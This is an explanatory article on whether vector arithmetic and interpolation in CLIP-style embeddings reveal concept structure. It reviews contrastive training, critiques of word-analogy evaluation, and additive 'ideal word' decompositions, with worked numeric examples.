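# Vector arithmetic and interpolation in CLIP-style embedding spaces: do they reveal how concepts are structured?

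## What CLIP-style embeddings are and what would count as concept structure

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. It turns images and text into vectors, called embeddings, so that an image and a caption that fits it get similar vectors. OpenCLIP, SigLIP and MetaCLIP work in much the same way, and the term "CLIP-style model" refers to any of these. People use these models to search for and classify images, and many image generators use one to turn the user's prompt into vectors.

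Because embeddings are vectors, one can do arithmetic on them. People subtract the embedding of "cat" from that of "dog" and add the difference to another embedding, or move in small steps from one embedding to another. They then look at which words or images lie nearest, or at what a generator draws. Some of the regularities they find would appear in almost any set of vectors, so the results, though often striking, may not show how the model organises concepts. To interpret them, we need to know what training does to the embeddings and what it leaves open.

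### How training places images and texts

A CLIP-style model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors of the same size. These vectors have 512 numbers in the ViT-B/32 variant, according to Hugging Face's *CLIP* documentation. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original CLIP on 400 million image–text pairs. At each step, the model takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every text. This gives about a billion scores, of which 32,768 belong to true pairs and the rest to mismatches. Contrastive training adjusts both encoders so that true pairs score higher and mismatches lower.

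The score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The model scales every embedding to length 1, so the cosine is just the dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates), and only the vectors' directions affect the score. For example, in two dimensions, an image might have the vector (3, 4), its true caption (4, 3) and another caption (12, 5). Without scaling, the dot products are 24 for the true caption and 56 for the wrong one, which scores higher only because its vector is longer. Dividing each vector by its length (5, 5 and 13) gives (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and roughly (0.92, 0.38). The true caption then scores 0.96 and the wrong one 0.86.

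Write $u_i$ for the scaled embedding of image i, $v_j$ for that of text j, and $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j / \tau$, where the temperature τ is a learned number that controls how much a small gap between cosines matters. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The left-hand logarithm measures how well the model picks the matching text for image i from the N texts, and the right-hand one measures how well it picks the matching image for text i from the N images. In the toy example, at CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, the gap of 0.10 between the two cosines gives the true caption a probability of about 80%. Radford and colleagues capped 1/τ at 100 during training. At that cap, the same gap gives a probability above 99.99%.

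The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. A matching image and caption therefore don't need a cosine similarity near 1, and images and texts can occupy separate regions of the space. This separation, called the modality gap, becomes important when people edit images with text. No term in the loss represents concepts, so training doesn't directly reward the model for building "red cube" out of something red and something cubic, or for putting a sensible meaning halfway between two captions. The same is true of SigLIP, which replaces the multiple-choice question with a separate yes-or-no question about each pair. If the embeddings do have such structure, it is a by-product of matching images to captions.

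### Texts as classifiers

The best-known use of the shared space is zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into categories without labelled examples of those categories. The user writes a sentence for each category ("a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog"), embeds the sentences, and assigns each image to the sentence with the highest cosine. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. They also averaged the embeddings of many phrasings for each category, which is a simple form of vector arithmetic.

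Each sentence here acts as a linear classifier, which scores an input z by a weighted sum, $w \cdot z$, with the text encoder supplying the weights w. The sign of $(w_{dog} - w_{cat}) \cdot z$ determines the choice between dog and cat. The difference between two text embeddings therefore sorts images by definition, but the model has to learn to sort them correctly. We can't conclude from either fact that adding the same difference to the embedding of a cat picture gives the embedding of a dog picture.

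Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, point out that zero-shot use constrains the image embeddings. A caption usually mentions only part of a picture, so the single text vector for "a photo of a person" has to work whether the person is holding a cat, lying under one, or alone. This is a reason to expect at least some regularity in how the embeddings combine concepts, even though the loss does not require it.

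### One vector per prompt, or seventy-seven

Everything so far concerns a single vector per text, but the text encoder produces more than one. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), adds a start marker and an end marker, pads the sequence to 77 positions, and produces a vector for each position. *STEDiff* (2026) explains that each vector depends only on the tokens up to and including its own. The end marker's vector is therefore the first that can reflect the whole text. CLIP passes this vector through a linear projection to get the text's embedding, called the pooled embedding. Search and zero-shot classification use this embedding, and it is the only text vector in the loss.

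Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely studied open image generator, uses the text encoder's output for every token position rather than a single pooled embedding. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, written by the developers of the version 1 series, specifies that the image-making network receives the "non-pooled output of the text encoder". This output is a matrix of 77 rows by 768 columns, or 59,136 numbers, compared with 768 in the pooled embedding. It enters the generator through cross-attention, in which each region of the emerging image takes a weighted average over the transformed rows. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) lists the pooled embedding as not applicable for versions 1.4 and 1.5, whereas SDXL itself takes in a pooled vector alongside the token vectors.

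Many demonstrations blur this distinction. *Which Way from B to A* (Karris, Flores and colleagues, 2025) interpolates between prompts in the 77-by-768 space and calls the matrices CLIP embeddings. This usage is common and doesn't affect the paper's goal of producing smoother image sequences. But it could lead readers to think that such a sequence follows a path through the space where CLIP compares images with texts, which it doesn't.

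The difference matters less in practice than the sizes suggest, because the end marker's vector has most of the influence on the picture. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, show that the padding vectors are near-copies of it. They then zeroed parts of the matrix in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 458 prompts for which the generator reproduces a training image. When they kept only the start marker and the vectors of the prompt's own words, the pictures barely resembled the original output, with a similarity of 0.04 on a copy-detection score. When they zeroed only the words' vectors, the similarity was 0.42, not far below the 0.5 that researchers in this area treat as a copy.

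Memorised prompts are an unusual sample, but other results are similar. In *Padding Tone* (2025), masking everything except the end marker lowered the match between image and prompt from 0.34 to 0.30 in SDXL and from 0.33 to 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2.

An experiment on the token matrix is therefore often, in effect, an experiment on the end marker's vector. This differs from an experiment on the pooled embedding, because the linear projection from that vector to the pooled embedding preserves sums and differences but generally not angles or lengths. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also never receives the pooled embedding scaled to length 1.

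*DOS* (2025) applies arithmetic separately to token vectors and to end-marker and pooled vectors, on the grounds that earlier work had tested it only on both kinds together. Adding "chocolate" minus "bread" to the token vector for "pretzel" produced an image of a chocolate-coated pretzel. Adding "Arctic" minus "desert" to the end-marker and pooled vectors for "a camel" put the camel in an arctic landscape.

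### Three claims about concepts

People draw three conclusions from demonstrations of this kind.

- **Compounds are sums of parts.** The embedding of "a red cube" is roughly an overall mean plus a vector for red plus a vector for cube, $z_{red,cube} \approx \bar{z} + a_{red} + b_{cube}$, and the same red vector serves for spheres and cones.
- **Differences are reusable edits.** "Dog" minus "cat" is a displacement that turns cats into dogs wherever one adds it, whatever the pose or background.
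- **Paths pass through intermediate meanings.** *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's generator DALL-E 2, describes blending two images as "traversing all of the concepts in CLIP's embedding space that occur between them".

These are not independent. If compounds were exact sums of their parts' vectors, then red cube minus blue cube would equal red sphere minus blue sphere, because the shape vector cancels, and the same color difference could be reused across shapes. The midpoint between red cube and blue cube would be the cube vector plus the midpoint of the red and blue vectors, but additivity does not determine whether that midpoint means purple, a bit of each color, or nothing.

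All three are versions of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in a vector space. The idea goes back to analogies between word vectors ("king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen"). Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, count 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

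Lee and colleagues criticize how people use the idea that features are directions. The strong version, that every feature is a direction, has known counterexamples, such as the circle that some language models use to represent the days of the week. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because its defender can always reply that a failed feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues want people to specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data for each claim, and whether the model uses the feature in producing its output or the feature can merely be read off the vector.

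Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that an edit is a displacement while a classifier's weight vector is a readout, and the two transform differently when the coordinates change. Suppose we stretch the first axis of a plane by a factor of two. The displacement (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but the readout (1, 1) has to become (0.5, 1) to keep giving the same answers. So a direction that detects dogs need not be the direction that makes an embedding more doglike. In the pooled space the two are at least comparable, because scaling to unit length and taking cosines fixes the geometry up to rotation. The geometry of the token matrix is not fixed in this way, because the generator's cross-attention weights could compensate for a stretch of the token vectors and leave the pictures unchanged.

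### Four tests of "meaningful"

Patterns are easy to find in embeddings, so a pattern should count as concept structure only if it passes tests that an accidental pattern would fail.

A concept vector should predict combinations that weren't used to find it. For example, a vector for red computed from cubes and spheres should help us predict where the embeddings of red cones lie. Uselis and colleagues run a version of this test on images that vary in several known factors. One of their datasets, dSprites, consists of simple figures that differ in shape, orientation, horizontal and vertical position, size and colour. They train one linear classifier per factor on 10% of all combinations and measure its accuracy on combinations left out of training.

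Evidence of concept structure should be stronger than what chance or an untrained encoder would produce. For example, an additive model with a mean, a colour difference and a shape difference can be fitted to the embeddings of a red cube, a blue cube, a red sphere and a blue sphere. It explains two-thirds of their variance on average even if the four embeddings are random noise. (This share of variance is usually called R², and 1 is a perfect fit.) Nearly perpendicular vectors are also common by chance. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have a cosine of typical size $1/\sqrt{512}$, about 0.04, so finding that the vectors for two concepts are nearly perpendicular means little by itself.

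An untrained encoder, a network with random weights, is the stricter comparison because it still reflects any regularity in the images and the architecture. Uselis and colleagues found that difference vectors for the same factor resemble one another more than those for different factors, even in a randomly initialised network. Training can therefore be credited only with lowering the similarity between different factors, which was 0.32 in the random network and about 0.1 in the trained models.

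Changing the vector should change the target concept in the output and leave unrelated concepts alone, a standard that Lee and colleagues describe for interventions on language models. In the camel example, the edit should add snow without changing the animal, the viewpoint or the style. One good picture shows only that an edit can work, so the test needs a success rate over many subjects and a measure of what else changed.

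Finally, the pattern should hold in the full space, not only in a plot. A two-dimensional plot of 768-dimensional vectors keeps only two coordinates per point, so points that overlap in the plot may be far apart in the other 766 dimensions. Uselis and colleagues show such a plot for DINOv3, an image-only encoder, in which position, size and colour form a neat grid. They then measure how well sums of parts fit the embeddings, and the fit is only partial for every model they tested.

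## Word analogies and why they were weaker evidence than they looked

*Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) studied the word vectors inside a neural language model and found that king − man + woman lands near queen. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced two fast ways of learning such vectors, which became known as word2vec. One of them, skip-gram, adjusts each word's vector to help predict nearby words in a text. As in CLIP, the training objective has no term that rewards analogies, which is why the analogy result attracted so much attention.

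### The parallelogram and how researchers scored it

Write an analogy as "a is to a\* as b is to b\*", for example man is to woman as king is to queen. The four vectors form a parallelogram if

$$a^* - a = b^* - b, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad b^* = b + a^* - a.$$

Researchers call the difference a\* − a the offset. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) note in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* that cognitive scientists first proposed this geometry as a model of analogy, before word2vec existed.

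In a space with hundreds of dimensions, b + a\* − a almost never lands exactly on a word. The standard test therefore takes the nearest word by cosine similarity as the answer:

$$\hat{x} = \underset{x \,\notin\, \{a,\,a^*,\,b\}}{\arg\max}\ \cos(x,\; b + a^* - a)$$

The answer is correct only if it is exactly b\*. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues wrote 19,544 such questions in 14 categories, including capitals, currencies, plurals and past tenses. With a vocabulary of 82,000 words as possible answers, skip-gram vectors got 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar right.

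In *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) showed that the rule combines three separate similarities and does not directly measure whether the offsets are parallel. For vectors of length 1, it picks the word x with the highest value of cos(x, king) + cos(x, woman) − cos(x, man). The rule can pick "queen" because it is close to "king" and somewhat closer to "woman" than to "man", even if the king-to-queen offset points in a rather different direction from the man-to-woman offset.

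### Putting the query words back

The rule also excludes the three query words as answers. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues mention this only in a parenthesis, but most of the score depends on it. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this restriction and found that the nearest word to b + a\* − a (for example, king + woman − man) was b itself (king) in 93% of cases and a\* (woman) in another 5%.

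Later papers found the same with other vectors. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) reports that accuracy on the 2013 questions fell from 74% to 21% for word2vec vectors trained on Google News when the query words were allowed as answers. *The word analogy testing caveat* (Schluter, 2018) reports a fall from 72% to 19% for GloVe, a similar method that fits vectors to word counts. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) reports that GloVe fell from 26% to 6% on BATS, a harder set of 98,000 questions.

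A person solving an analogy would also rule out the words in the question, as Linzen concedes. But a score that relies on this rule is partly a score for the rule, and it can produce false findings. Nissim and colleagues give the example of gender bias. For "he is to doctor as she is to…", the word2vec vectors give "nurse" under the usual rule, and people have cited such answers as proof of bias in the vectors. Under that rule, however, "doctor" is not a possible answer. When Nissim and colleagues allowed it, "doctor" came first. (They don't doubt that word vectors contain human biases, only that this test is a good way to find them.)

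Once b is excluded as an answer, its nearest neighbour has a good chance of being chosen, and for many questions that neighbour is correct. Linzen measured this with baselines that omit or reverse part of the arithmetic. Choosing the nearest neighbour of b, with no offset, solved 70% of the plural questions, because "bananas" is usually the closest word to "banana". Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it solved 45%. Across all categories, the full rule scored 60% in one set of vectors, compared with about 24% for the nearest neighbour of b and 31% for the word nearest to b + a\*. So the offset does contribute, but a good deal of the raw score comes from which words were already close together.

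Linzen also reversed the questions. If the offset from city to state were consistent, subtracting it should lead back from state to city about equally well. Instead, accuracy on US cities and states fell from 69% to 17%. This relation can't form exact parallelograms, because one offset could lead from both Chicago and Springfield to Illinois only if the two cities had the same vector. But accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% for common capitals, where each country is paired with only one city.

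Accuracy also depended heavily on how close b was to the answer, b\*. Rogers and colleagues found that GloVe solved 86% of questions when the cosine between the two was between 0.8 and 0.9, and about 1% when it was below 0.1. The offsets also varied within a relation. They list ten attempts to get from "marry" to "remarry" using pairs such as tell–retell and adjust–readjust. Only apply–reapply worked, and the others led to words like "marries", "betrothed" and "eloped".

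### Weak parallelism above chance

*Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) shows that offsets in word2vec are about as long as the word vectors themselves. This contradicts Rogers and colleagues and Schluter, who suggest that the offsets are tiny and that the arithmetic barely moves b. Long offsets are expected in high dimensions, because even two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5, which is a high similarity for two words, differ by a vector of length 1.

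The reason b wins is that the offsets aren't parallel enough. Write $o_a = a^* - a$ and $o_b = b^* - b$, and suppose that all word vectors have length 1. The right answer b\* beats b when $b + o_a$ has the larger dot product with b\*, so when

$$(b + o_a)\cdot(b^* - b) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad o_a \cdot o_b > 1 - b\cdot b^*.$$

The right-hand side is half the squared length of $o_b$, because $\|b^* - b\|^2 = 2 - 2\,b\cdot b^*$. If the two offsets are equally long, the condition becomes $\cos(o_a, o_b) > 0.5$, an angle of less than 60 degrees. For grammatical endings, the relations that word2vec represents best, Fournier and colleagues measured a mean cosine of about 0.3 between offsets. That is too low for $b^*$ to score higher than $b$, but far above the roughly 0.06 typical of random directions in 300 dimensions.

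Offsets with a clear common direction can therefore fail the test when the query words are allowed as answers. The BATS results fit this account. When Rogers and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the three nearest words, allowing the query words lowered GloVe's accuracy only from 39% to 34%, because the right word often ranked just behind b.

Even when offsets share a direction, the vectors may not represent a relation. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the offset from France to Beijing. To test for this, Fournier and colleagues shuffled the pairs within each relation and compared the offsets of true pairs with those of shuffled pairs. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two true offsets are more alike than two shuffled ones,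 so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows the results for word2vec, averaged over ten relations of each type.

| Type of relation | Example | Mean cosine, true pairs | Mean cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical endings | student–students | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | bake–baker | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| World knowledge | Athens–Greece | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
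| Synonyms, opposites, categories | sofa–couch | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Grammatical endings clearly do have a consistent offset. For world knowledge, which supplied many of the famous examples, most of the parallelism remains when the words are paired incorrectly, so it mostly reflects where the two groups of words lie. Analogy scores don't reveal this difference, since word2vec scores slightly higher on world knowledge than on word formation even though pairing consistency is lower for world knowledge.

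The test can also rank sets of vectors wrongly. Numberbatch, which combines text statistics with a database of common-sense facts, has the highest pairing consistency of the six sets that Fournier and colleagues compared. On grammatical endings it scores 0.92, compared with 0.85 for word2vec, but it solves only 36% of the analogies, while word2vec solves 69%.

### Why parallelograms arise at all

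Word2vec places words that occur in similar contexts near one another. Schluter argues that this gives no reason to expect parallelograms, since swapping the vectors of "Dane" and "Frenchman" would keep the nationalities as tightly grouped but break the analogy with "Danish" and "French". She concludes that analogies in word vectors arise by chance. The shuffling results are evidence against this conclusion, and several groups have offered explanations based on how often words occur together.

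These explanations use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words i and j appear near each other with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log\frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}$$

In a separate 2014 paper, Levy and Goldberg showed that skip-gram, in its usual form, approximately factorises the table of PMI values. Skip-gram learns two vectors for each word, a word vector and a context vector. The dot product of one word's word vector with another word's context vector approximates the pair's PMI minus a constant. The vectors are therefore a compressed record of co-occurrence counts, so a parallelogram among them should correspond to some pattern in those counts.

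Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive such a pattern from a simple model. Each word has d attributes, such as royal or not and male or female, and each attribute has the value +1 or −1. The main assumption is that every attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, two words that agree on attribute k co-occur more often by a factor of $1+s_k$, and two that disagree co-occur less often by a factor of $1-s_k$. The effects multiply:

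$$\frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)} = \prod_{k=1}^{d} (1 + s_k\,\alpha_i^k\,\alpha_j^k)$$

Here $\alpha_i^k$ is the value of attribute k for word i. For example, suppose s is 0.8 for royalty and 0.5 for gender, and the context word is "prince". "King" matches it on both attributes, which gives 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7. "Queen" gets 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, "man" 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 and "woman" 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. (Age would multiply all four numbers by the same factor.) Going from king to queen and going from man to woman both divide the value by three, even though the differences, −1.8 and −0.2, are not equal.

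Taking logarithms turns equal ratios into equal differences. Because the product $\alpha_i^k\alpha_j^k$ is always +1 or −1, the logarithm of each factor is a constant plus a multiple of that product, so

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \delta + \sum_{k=1}^{d}\gamma_k\,\alpha_i^k\,\alpha_j^k, \qquad \gamma_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}.$$

Leaving aside the constant δ, which is the same for every pair of words, we can now write down vectors whose dot products reproduce this sum:

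$$W_i = (\sqrt{\gamma_1}\,\alpha_i^1,\ \ldots,\ \sqrt{\gamma_d}\,\alpha_i^d)$$

"King" and "queen" differ only in the gender coordinate, and "man" and "woman" differ in the same coordinate by the same amount. So $W_{queen} - W_{king} = W_{woman} - W_{man}$, and the four words form an exact parallelogram.

Korchinski and colleagues tested predictions from the derivation on Wikipedia. As predicted, vectors built from the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratios solved more analogies than vectors built from the ratios themselves. Analogies should also survive without the co-occurrences between paired words, since the vector for "king" depends on its co-occurrence with the whole vocabulary and "queen" is only one entry. Korchinski and colleagues set these co-occurrences to zero for all the pairs in a relation, and accuracy barely fell, so the offset does not come from texts that mention kings and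 queens together.

Real words violate the independence assumption, which may explain why the offsets between their vectors are only weakly parallel. "Queen" is also the name of a rock band, as Rogers and colleagues point out, so the contexts of "king" and "queen" differ in more than gender.

Rival explanations derive parallelograms from other assumptions. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) treats a text's topic as a slowly drifting vector and assumes that words are more likely to appear the better their vectors align with it. If word vectors also spread evenly in all directions, their dot products match PMI. Korchinski and colleagues object that an even spread would make every dimension of the PMI table equally important, but in Wikipedia a few dimensions matter far more than the rest.

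Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, instead relate the distance between two word vectors to a shifted version of the words' PMI. Four words then form a parallelogram when they lie in a plane and opposite sides have equal shifted PMI, so that king–queen matches man–woman and king–man matches queen–woman. The predicted link between distance and shifted PMI holds moderately well, with a correlation above 0.5. However, Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, consider it unlikely that the four words lie in a plane, because real offsets are far from parallel.

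*Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) rearranges the equation to king + woman = man + queen and treats each side as a paraphrase of the other. In this account, the words found around "king" and "woman" together resemble those found around "man" and "queen" together. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (Allen, 2022) gives the identity that connects paraphrase to addition. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a pair of words with a context word c equals the sum of each word's PMI with c, plus terms that are zero if the two words are independent both in general and given c.

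Fournier and Dunbar tested this explanation on 100 million characters of Wikipedia and found little support for it. Only 16% of the word pairs it requires appeared together within a five-word window, though vectors trained on the same text with the same window solved analogies at the usual rate. They ranked the paraphrases they could compute against all 100 million pairs of common words. In nearly every category, millions of other pairs were on average better paraphrases than the one the analogy called for.

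### What carries over to other embedding spaces

The scoring problem arises wherever someone adds a difference vector to an embedding and looks up the nearest item. If the candidate list excludes the starting item or is very short, a correct answer that is already nearby can rank first whichever way the difference vector points. To apply Linzen's baselines and the shuffled-pair control to CLIP, one can search without adding the difference, search after subtracting it, or add a difference taken from mismatched pairs. Only improvement over these controls is evidence for the offset.

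The word counts behind the statistical explanations carry information about meaning. "Queen" and "woman" share contexts that "king" and "man" lack because people write differently about women and men, so an offset that captures this difference captures something about the concepts. The offset is also learned from data, unlike the part of the score that comes from excluding the query words. Under these explanations, the offset represents a consistent change of context, and Rogers and colleagues warn against reading it as a semantic feature such as "femaleness". A parallelogram also doesn't show that a model uses the offset for anything.

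This reasoning is not specific to word2vec. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) shows that a contrastive-style objective is enough to make analogous word offsets parallel. CLIP's loss is also contrastive, so CLIP could acquire additive structure for a similar reason if the concepts in a picture affect its caption independently of one another.

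## Compound concepts as sums of parts: the definition and why sums might arise

The parallelogram of king, queen, man and woman is the smallest case of a general pattern in which each compound combines one value from each of several factors. In captions such as "a photo of a red car", the factors are colour and object, with dozens of colours and hundreds of objects. In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) define what it means for a whole grid of such compounds to be additive and ask when a CLIP-style model would produce an additive grid.

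### What makes a set of embeddings additive

Write $z_{c,o}$ for the embedding of the caption with colour c and object o. The grid has an additive decomposition if there are a mean vector $\bar z$, one vector $a_c$ for each colour and one vector $b_o$ for each object such that

$$z_{c,o} = \bar z + a_c + b_o, \qquad \sum_c a_c = 0, \qquad \sum_o b_o = 0.$$

A further factor, such as size or background, adds one more term. Trager and colleagues call the vectors $a_c$ and $b_o$ ideal words.

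The two conditions on the right make the ideal words unique. Without them, we could add any vector to every colour vector and subtract it from every object vector without changing the sums, so no single vector would mean anything. The conditions also make each ideal word relative to the other values of its factor. The vector for red represents red as opposed to the other colours in the grid, so it changes if we add or remove colours.

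Equivalently, the difference between two compounds must not depend on what they share, so red car minus blue car equals red house minus blue house. This condition is enough because we can get from any compound to any other by changing one factor at a time. If each change, such as red to blue or car to house, always adds the same vector, then every compound is a sum of vectors for its parts. The differences must match in both length and direction, whereas word2vec's offsets are only weakly parallel.

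Additive embeddings also span few dimensions. If the factors have $n_1, \ldots, n_k$ values, the embeddings span at most $1 + \sum_i (n_i - 1)$ dimensions. The mean contributes one, and each factor contributes at most $n_i - 1$ because its vectors sum to zero. For example, the MIT-States dataset contains photographs labelled with an attribute and an object. Its 115 attributes and 245 objects make 28,175 possible captions. That many arbitrary vectors would span all 768 dimensions of the CLIP model that Trager and colleagues used, whereas additive ones would span at most 359, so exact additivity in a grid of this size would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

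### A worked example

Real embeddings are not exactly additive, so in practice one looks for the additive set closest to them. Trager and colleagues prove that averaging finds it. With n colours and m objects,

$$\bar z = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{c,o} z_{c,o}, \qquad a_c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{o} z_{c,o} - \bar z, \qquad b_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} z_{c,o} - \bar z.$$

This choice minimises the total squared distance between the embeddings and their sums of parts. Averaging works because every colour occurs once with every object, so the object vectors cancel when we average the embeddings of all the red objects.

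Suppose that four captions have the two-dimensional embeddings red car (3, 1), blue car (1, 1), red house (3, 3) and blue house (1, 4). Their mean is (2, 2.25). The two red compounds average (3, 2), so the ideal word for red is (3, 2) − (2, 2.25) = (1, −0.25). In the same way, blue is (−1, 0.25), car is (0, −1.25) and house is (0, 1.25). The prediction for blue house is therefore

$$(2, 2.25) + (-1, 0.25) + (0, 1.25) = (1, 3.75).$$

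| Compound | Embedding | Sum of parts | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | (3, 1) | (3, 0.75) | (0, 0.25) |
| Blue car | (1, 1) | (1, 1.25) | (0, −0.25) |
| Red house | (3, 3) | (3, 3.25) | (0, −0.25) |
| Blue house | (1, 4) | (1, 3.75) | (0, 0.25) |

The sums account for about 98% of the variance. The rest is an interaction, the part of the embedding that depends on colour and object jointly. Going from car to house raises the second coordinate by 2 for red objects and by 3 for blue ones, so no single "house" vector can produce both changes.

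The fit looks better than it should, because the embedding of blue house went into the averages that predict it. If we leave it out and complete the parallelogram from the other three embeddings, we get (1, 3), which misses by (0, 1), four times as much as the fit did.

Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, give a formula for the interaction. For blue house it is

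$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(z_{blue,house} - z_{red,house} - z_{blue,car} + z_{red,car}\right) = (0, 0.25),$$

which is zero exactly when the four points form a parallelogram. They also show that any set of embeddings splits uniquely into a mean, a part for each factor, a part for each pair of factors, and so on. Since even random vectors split in this way, only small interactions are evidence of additive structure. In Sentence-T5, a text-only encoder, the attribute–object pairs with large interactions were those with a strong meaning of their own.

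CLIP scales its embeddings to length 1, which the example leaves out. Four points on a sphere can still form a parallelogram, but it has to be a rectangle, because a plane cuts a sphere in a circle and any parallelogram with all its corners on a circle is a rectangle. So if embeddings of length 1 are exactly additive, the colour differences are perpendicular to the object differences.

When additivity is only approximate, the sums generally do not lie on the sphere. *Compositionality with Primitives* (Vaish, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing variant of the decomposition that accounts for the curvature. It starts from the point on the sphere that minimizes the total squared distance to the embeddings, measured along the surface. It represents each embedding as an arrow from that point in the flat space touching the sphere there, with the arrow's length equal to the embedding's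 distance along the surface. It then averages the arrows for each attribute and each object, adds the average arrows for a compound's attribute and object, and maps the result back onto the sphere.

### Why an ideal word is not the embedding of a word

It would be simpler to embed "green" and "house" separately and add the results. But CLIP's text encoder processes a caption as a whole, and "green" can affect the embedding differently from one phrase to the next. The ideal word for green is an average over these phrases, and it need not coincide with the embedding of any text. (Trager and colleagues found that ideal words also classify images better than the embeddings of separate words.)

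Their main example is the phrase "green house", which can suggest a greenhouse. They computed ideal words from captions combining five colours with four objects, then generated images from them with Stable Diffusion 2.1. With the ordinary prompt "a photo of a green house", the word "house" changed the meaning of "green". When they instead supplied the mean plus the ideal words for "green" and "house", they got green-coloured houses. The ideal word for "green" is averaged across the objects, and with most of them "green" just means the colour.

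This demonstration used the token vectors, not the pooled embedding, and it is a set of pictures without a success rate.

Averaging reduces the special meaning of "green house" but doesn't remove it. Suppose that the grid of five colours and four objects is additive except for an extra vector e in the embedding of "green house". A quarter of e enters the average for green, a fifth enters the average for house, and a twentieth enters the mean. The sum for "green house" adds the two averages and subtracts the mean, so it contains 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/20 = 40% of e. In a grid of three colours and two objects, it would contain 67%. Trager and colleagues therefore allow weighted averages, so that "house" can be given less weight when computing green.

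A factor's values can be phrases as well as single words. Trager and colleagues also treated "a photo of a" and "a picture of a" as two values of one factor, which they combined with factors for place, object and person. The ideal-word vectors for the two phrases were comparatively short, as expected for a factor that hardly changes the meaning.

### Sums and conditional independence

The statistical explanations of word analogies rely on factors that affect word counts independently. Trager and colleagues derive a similar result for CLIP. As before, let u be the embedding of an image and τ the temperature. Among the captions in a grid, the model gives the caption with colour c and object o the probability

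$$p(c,o \mid u) = \frac{e^{z_{c,o}\cdot u/\tau}}{\sum_{c',o'} e^{z_{c',o'}\cdot u/\tau}}.$$

The model is log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of this probability is a dot product plus a term that is the same for every caption. If $z_{c,o}$ is a sum, the exponential of the dot product is a product of a colour term and an object term. Colour and object are then conditionally independent given the image, so for a fixed image, learning that the caption mentions a house does not change the odds of red versus blue.

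The converse also holds. Independence means that p(red car) × p(blue house) = p(red house) × p(blue car) for every image. Taking logarithms gives

$$(z_{red,car} + z_{blue,house} - z_{red,house} - z_{blue,car})\cdot u = 0.$$

If the image embeddings span the whole space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. The expression in brackets must then be zero, so the four caption embeddings form a parallelogram. The same argument applies to every pair of colours and every pair of objects, so the whole grid is additive.

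In the worked example, the expression in brackets is (0, 1). For an image at (0.6, 0.8) and a temperature of 1, the odds of blue against red are about 2.2 times ($e^{0.8}$) as high for houses as for cars. CLIP's trained temperature makes the odds much more sensitive to the dot product. When 1/τ is at its cap of 100, a dot product of 0.01 changes the odds by a factor of 2.7. A model can therefore have nearly additive embeddings and still treat colour and object as strongly dependent.

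This only restates a fact about the model's vectors as a fact about its probabilities. It explains why sums arise only if real captions have independent factors and training makes the model reproduce the captions' statistics.

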